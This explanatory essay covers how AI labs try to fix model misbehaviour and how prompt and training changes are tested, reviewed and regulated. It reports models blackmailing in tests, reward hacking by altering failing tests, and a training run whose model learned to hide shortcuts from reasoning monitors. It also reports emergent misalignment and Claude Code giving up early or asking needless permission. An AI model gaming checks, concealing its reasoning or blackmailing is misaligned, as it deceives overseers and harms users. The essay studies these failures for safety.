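Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a less encouraging result two months earlier. Researchers took a model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, a second on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

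On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. On tests less closely related to the documents, the differences mostly disappeared. The copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour had similar scores on five of the seven chat tests. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

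The two companies' results are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, while Anthropic combined its documents with other training. Both found an improvement on blackmail. But OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, so including reasons in the training data does not guarantee a broad effect.

Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement, and the article makes the case for Lindsey's field. But Lindsey's team investigates Claude's misbehaviour after it happens,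 so it sees many cases where training failed.

The best evidence that training against a test can improve behavior beyond that test comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten measured faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents may have succeeded where Anthropic's first attempt on blackmail failed because they had to improve results on several tests of each fault at once and could try many methods, since each trial took about half an hour on one processor.

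### A penalty that made a model hide its shortcuts

A reward signal can also teach a model something nobody intended. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the AI security startup Gray Swan, which explains that if training gives a reward whenever a check succeeds, the model may find a way to satisfy the check and leave the real work undone. For example, a programming model might alter a failing test instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking.

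Penalising shortcuts is the obvious remedy, but Google found that a misplaced penalty can hide them. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run not used in any released product. A penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before each answer as well. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in that reasoning.

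The model was still taking shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reproduces the passage with the other figures. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Features of its solutions that usually go with hacking became 26 per cent more common.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Of these, 11 at the start and 46 at the end would have gone unmentioned, roughly a fourfold increase. Anyone who judged the run by how often suspicious words appeared would have reported a large improvement.

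Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed about the same throughout, so the penalty had probably caused the drop. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give this accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Steven Adler had a similar worry that prompting ChatGPT not to flatter might only teach it to avoid obvious flattery. Training had a similar effect in Google's run. A mistake introduced by training is also harder to spot than a bad line in a prompt, because nobody can find it by reading the weights.

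Laboratories seem able to reduce reward hacking. In Gray Swan's test of 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 per cent, while models from several other companies had rates above 10 per cent. TechRadar describes the rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models as an improvement, but the scores don't show which changes in training produced it.

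### Narrow training with broad effects

The blackmail fix didn't spread far enough, but a model can also learn something harmful from training on a narrow task and apply it far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on code with security holes and discovered by accident that it also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

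*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course. Since the code barely changed, the difference must have come from the intention it implied.

The effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 41 per cent. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears in models of many families and sizes, even when training changes only a very small part of the model. But the same paper cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge marks the same answers, so figures like 41 per cent are approximate.

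The damage also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict which questions a model would answer badly after narrow training from its internal activity on those questions beforehand. They also tried different training schedules, but did not find a strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and did less harm elsewhere.

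The cause is disputed, but one explanation is that the original model can already write as an ill-intentioned character, and the bad examples make it do so more often. The persona paper supports this with an experiment on a pattern of internal activity that exists before the narrow training. Blocking the pattern during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a copy without that training produced rates of up to 45.4 per cent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the spread should count as "emergent", given how the original model represents the training examples.

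All these experiments used harmful training data, so teaching an assistant that customers have 30 days to request a refund shouldn't make it malicious. OpenAI's goblin case is closer to everyday product work, because a harmless reward for one personality changed the vocabulary of all the others. A hurried team could also include bad examples without noticing. If the shop's sample conversations showed clerks turning away customers with valid claims, the assistant might learn to be unhelpful about deliveries and repairs too.

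Such damage is hard to repair. In the persona paper, editing the weights after training left the bad disposition in place. In the activation-steering study, adjusting Llama's internal activity as it wrote reduced the share of misaligned answers from 41 per cent to between 21 and 24 per cent. Returning to the earlier weights is safer.

### A trial to find out which fix lasts

A team can take a shortcut when retraining a model as well as when editing its prompt. Training the model on last week's complaints until it handles them correctly may stop the visible fault without fixing its cause. If so, it is still a quick fix, even if it takes several days. Adding a line to the prompt and testing it on varied cases may be the more careful repair.

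Finding out whether a prompt change or retraining lasts longer would take a trial of both on the same fault. Flattery would be a good test case because it is common, harmful and hard to define. Researchers would take four copies of one model and leave the first unchanged. They would add a tested line to the second copy's system prompt, train the third on reported cases of flattery, and train the fourth on varied cases with reasons. Everyone developing a fix would see the same complaints, and a separate group would keep other cases hidden from them.

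The hidden cases should include new wordings, new subjects and other companies' system prompts. As in a test of a prompt line alone, the marking should be blind and should count good answers that the change spoiled, such as a refusal to praise work that deserves it. The researchers would also need separate tests on unrelated tasks to catch side effects like those Betley and colleagues found.

Some of the cases should come from real use, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how they were being tested. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though those with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

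The researchers would then repeat the measurements in long conversations, with 20 unrelated lines added to every copy's prompt, and after another round of post-training for some other purpose. If prompt lines are the weaker fix, the second copy should get worse as its prompt gets longer, while the fourth stays about the same. If training is as narrow as Lindsey suggests, the third and perhaps the fourth should do well on the complaints from the start but poorly on the hidden cases. The extra round of post-training could weaken either kind of fix.

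The last stage would be a move to a new base model, whose weights contain none of the earlier corrections. Developers could copy the prompt line across in a minute and reuse the training examples, but they would have to repeat the training. The researchers should record how much time and computing each fix needs to keep flattery below an agreed rate on both models, since a fix that works only with constant attention is not very durable.

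A university could run a small version of this trial on an open-weight model. If training took half an hour on one processor, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, each run would cost about a dollar at the price used earlier for Olmo. Most of the money would go to collecting the hidden cases and paying people to mark the answers.

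## Which checks and rules make quick fixes safer?

Anthropic tested one quick fix for several weeks and found no problems, but withdrew it four days after release. The company's April 2026 report on Claude Code explains how the fix passed testing and lists the checks Anthropic planned to add.

### A length limit that passed its tests

Opus 4.7 wrote more than the model before it. According to Anthropic, the extra text made it smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. The company shortened the answers partly through training and partly through a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail." It shipped with the model on 16 April.

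By then Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code that dated from early March. During the investigation, staff ran ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations than they had used to approve the length limit. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit from the prompt on 20 April. Anthropic found the problem quickly partly by luck, because older faults had prompted the investigation.

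InfoQ (2026) attributes the original miss to evaluations too narrow to detect a drop of that size. The number of test tasks matters as well as their variety. If Claude Code completed 70 per cent of tasks without the line and 67 per cent with it, a team that used different tasks for each version would need about 3,800 per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Running the same tasks with and without the line would require far fewer. If the line made Claude Code fail 5 per cent of tasks it would otherwise complete, and complete 2 per cent it would otherwise fail, about 600 tasks would be enough. A team with only 100 tasks would usually miss the drop, even if it studied the results for weeks.

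A broader set of tests also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 evaluations has a 5 per cent chance of showing a drop by accident, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Anthropic did not publish how many evaluations it ran, but a false alarm is less likely when two models show the same drop.

### Two changes meant to reduce waiting

The other two faults in Anthropic's report came from attempts to make Claude Code faster. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher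 default. It had misjudged how much users would mind the slightly worse results.

On 26 March Anthropic made a change to speed up sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

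The error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and daily use by staff. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the error in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the customers' version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

One customer had measured a decline before Anthropic published its report. Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 of her company's Claude Code sessions. In TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, she reported that a check for Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission had gone from no alerts in early March to about ten a day. Laurenzo linked the decline to a setting that, according to Anthropic, only hid the reasoning. Her logs were good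 evidence of a change but weaker evidence of its cause.

### The checks Anthropic promised

Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Separate testing matters because a length limit written for Opus 4.7 also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Under new guidance, the company's programmers should apply a line meant for one model only to that model.

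Anthropic also promised to keep running ablations on each line of the prompt. This can catch a line that does harm only in combination with others, as Anthropic says the length limit did. Suppose two lines are harmless separately but together lower an evaluation score by 3 points. A developer who tests each line in an otherwise empty prompt will find no harm, but removing either line from the full prompt will raise the score by 3 points. The developer still has to decide which line to delete.

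Anthropic added "soak periods" and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less capable. During a soak period, a finished change stays in limited use for a set time before everyone gets it. This helps only if the early users use the product as customers do. For example, they could have noticed the caching error only if they had left sessions idle for an hour.

Gradual release protects people less than one might expect if the company relies on complaints to find faults. If it needs 200 complaints to notice a fault, and one bad session in 100 leads to a complaint, there will be about 20,000 bad sessions before it notices, whether the new version goes to all users or only 5 per cent. The smaller release takes 20 times as long to reach that number. The benefit of gradual release comes from comparing the 5 per cent with everyone else. Anthropic believes the caching error made customers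 use up their allowances faster, and a comparison between the two groups could have exposed that in days.

Anthropic also wanted more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code, and it improved its automated code reviewer. When it ran the reviewer on the faulty caching code again, Opus 4.7 found the error, but only with access to the related code. Opus 4.6 did not find it. This was a single test on a bug that Anthropic already knew about.

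The table gives a rough judgement of which checks would have caught each fault.

| Check | Length limit | Caching error | Lower reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad evaluations on each model | Yes | Only if a test left a session idle | Tests had already shown the loss |
| Ablation of each prompt line | Yes | No, the error was in code | No |
| Staff using the public version | Possibly | Possibly, though another change hid it | Possibly |
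| Soak period | Possibly | Only with idle sessions | Probably |
| Gradual release with a comparison group | Only with a large group | Probably | Probably |
| Better automated code review | No | Probably | No |

No single check covers all three changes. Lowering the reasoning effort is the hardest to prevent by testing, because Anthropic knew about the loss and chose to accept it.

### An edit that avoided review

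Some prompt changes go live without being tested. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt without permission, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's policies.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made the edit got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. The company had blamed an unauthorised change in February too, when Grok briefly censored some sources. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, xAI did not explain how the person had such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first.

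The person who changed Grok's prompt bypassed the process in which staff would have run evaluations, so better evaluations would not have helped. xAI needed software that blocks a new prompt until a second employee approves it. The company promised to add checks of this kind, have a team watch for bad answers around the clock, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

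Publishing prompts makes a strange edit easier to spot and discourages employees from making one. But readers see a change only when the company posts it, and they cannot easily confirm that the published text is what the model receives. Publication also doesn't stop a company from approving bad instructions. In July 2025, less than two months after making these promises, xAI deliberately told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

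The "MechaHitler" posts a few days later followed a software update that revived old instructions, so a rule covering only direct edits to the prompt might not have applied. A better check would compare the full text about to reach the model with the last approved version and stop the update if they differ. The furniture shop could do this with a few lines of code. xAI's monitoring team should also have limited the damage, but the company took 16 hours to disable the bot.

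### Rules that ask to see the prompt

Governments have become interested in system prompts, largely because officials can read them. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) compared what policies assume about system prompts with what researchers have found. They started with 923 records, mostly from 2022 to 2025, and narrowed them to 287 papers that made a distinct claim about what system prompts can achieve.

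They sorted the claims into eight goals, including keeping a model's behaviour stable, making the model more secure and adapting it to a particular job. Papers disagreed about the claims under every goal. One paper called changing a model through its prompt "almost seamless", while another described users as "essentially operating blind". Some researchers reported that prompts blocked many attacks, and others reported that attackers could easily extract the prompts.

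Part of this disagreement probably comes from the variety of models and tasks. Neumann and colleagues collected claims rather than combining measurements, and most of the papers they reviewed predate today's models. Their review is therefore good evidence that a prompt's effect depends on the circumstances, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how often prompts fail.

Their main warning is about a "false sense of control". An official may assume that a prompt shows both what the company wants and what the model will do. If the prompt doesn't reliably predict the model's behavior, a company can satisfy the official with a well-written prompt while the product continues to misbehave. For example, an inspector who read only Grok 4's prompt would have found no problem, even though the model was searching for Elon Musk's opinions.

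The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's obligations. For the most advanced models, it asks companies to write a specification that sets out the model's principles, their order of priority, the subjects it should refuse, and its system prompt. The model's evaluators should receive this document. Giving them the system prompt is a sensible start, because they can compare what the company intended with what the model does.

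Neumann and colleagues found that the code did not require companies to number prompt versions, log changes or repeat an evaluation after changing a prompt. It also didn't cover products whose instructions come from several companies. If a laboratory had given evaluators a prompt containing Anthropic's length limit on 16 April, the prompt would have been out of date by 20 April, and a change log would have been the easiest way for evaluators to find out. If the furniture shop then added thirty lines of its own instructions to the laboratory's model, the evaluators would have tested different instructions from the ones used with the shop's customers.

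In the United States, Executive Order 14319, also from July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes a neutral model as one that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A supplier may show that its model is neutral by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

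In a December 2025 memo, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, explained how to apply the order. At a minimum, agencies should obtain standard documents describing the model, system or data. They may also ask about training, evaluations, a company's own controls, and changes made by third parties. Neumann and colleagues point out that system prompts come up under all of these except evaluations. Unlike the EU code, the memo therefore allows for several companies adding instructions. But it doesn't clearly require anyone to test what those instructions do.

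A few other governments have gone further on particular points. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is trying out language models for judging procurement applications, and says it will keep change controls for its prompts as well as its models and data. Draft guidance from Singapore proposes testing how system prompts affect whether a model discloses private data or blocks harmless requests. Britain's ethics framework for public bodies recommends documenting system prompts. The EU and US policies lack change control and testing, but these examples suggest that adding both is practical, at least for a government's own projects.

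A badly designed rule could make quick fixes slower without making them safer. Requiring a full evaluation first would have delayed OpenAI's Sunday-night change to ChatGPT's prompt and left users with the flattery for longer. A regulator could instead allow emergency changes at once if the company logs them immediately and tests them within a few days. The rule would also have to cover filters, routing and harness settings, or a hurried company could avoid it by making the change there.

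### What it costs to wait

A check helps under deadline pressure only if someone can insist on it and the company can bear the delay. For example, members of Anthropic's Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the system prompt has a code owner, an employee who must approve any change to it.

Holding back one line disrupts a launch much less than holding back a model. If the owner had refused the length limit on 15 April, Anthropic could still have released Opus 4.7 the next day, though its answers would have been longer. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour faults block a launch is harder to keep, because blocking a launch stops the whole release. An owner's approval also has limited value when the tests are poor. This owner would have seen weeks of good test results and had little reason to object.

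Longer answers used computing power that Anthropic was short of. Fortune (2026) reported that the company seemed to be in a more difficult position than its rivals because it had probably grown much faster than it expected. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic denied that the lower reasoning effort had anything to do with this shortage. It has said it made that change because of long waits, and it did not describe any rush when explaining the length limit. But during a shortage, managers always have a reason to approve changes that save computing power, regardless of the release date, so the quality effects of those changes need to be tested especially carefully.

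Once broad evaluations exist, they should be fairly easy to run even under a deadline. At 50 cents a task, running 600 tasks with and without a new line on three models would cost $1,800 and could finish overnight. Building the tests takes much longer. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that customers need a long time to create good evaluations, and that this holds them back more than a lack of tools. A company therefore has to build them between launches, when the work is also easiest to postpone.

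Ablation can also save money. According to OpenAI's advice on prompting GPT-5.6, quoted by Willison, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent in a sample of its coding tests and cut costs by 33 to 67 per cent. Teams can also run ablations after launch, so a release date is no reason to skip them.

Soak periods are the check most vulnerable to deadline pressure, because adding computers doesn't shorten them. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, counts 42 days between the releases of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and 60 between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A two-week soak would have taken up a third of the first interval. If a fix corrects a behaviour that the next model may not have, a manager could reasonably ask whether it is still worth releasing after that wait. Gradual release is easier to defend, since some users get the change on the planned date. Anthropic evidently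 had a way to limit a trial, since Fortune reported that within days of launching Opus 4.7 the company tested a change to its pricing page on about 2 per cent of new sign-ups.

Laws and purchasing rules affect who can waive a check. A manager who can cancel an internal soak period just before a launch cannot cancel a condition in a federal contract. The EU code has less force because companies choose whether to sign it. Companies accept disclosure more readily than testing, perhaps partly because even a hurried company can copy its prompt into a document in minutes.

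### Have companies kept their promises?

The best evidence comes from Willison's July 2026 interview with Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar, three months after Anthropic's report. Besides the code owner, they described separate prompts for different models, which should stop a line written for one model from harming another. The team tests prompt changes on a set of outside evaluations and a larger internal set. After an incident, it adds the code that caused it to the tests for its automated reviewer.

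Wu also described new evaluations for habits that annoy users, such as telling them to go to sleep or stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. Staff rank the complaints and write tests for the worst ones first. When Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change had improved the product, Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence".

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic kept several of its promises, although it comes from two employees speaking at a public event. Neither mentioned soak periods or gradual release for prompt changes. Outsiders can't easily check the prompt because Anthropic doesn't publish it. Willison said he has to intercept Claude Code's traffic to read it. He wants it published, and Wu said she would note that as a feature request.

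Anthropic had also promised better checks before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) described three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse that August and September. After the April report, a user on the forum Hacker News asked why the "Quality evaluations in more places" promised in September had caught neither the length limit nor the caching error. The earlier faults were in a different part of the system, so Anthropic may have added the evaluations without covering Claude Code's prompt. The company seems to have aimed each round of promises mainly at the kind of fault that had just occurred.

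Outsiders also can't tell from the number of complaints whether the new checks work. Maier reports that within a week of Opus 5's release in July, users were complaining that it buried its answers in explanation, much the same fault the length limit was meant to correct. Those complaints could mean that the new checks had stopped Anthropic from shipping another crude limit, or only that the new model was wordy. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish a log of its prompt changes, including rejected ones, with the test results for each.
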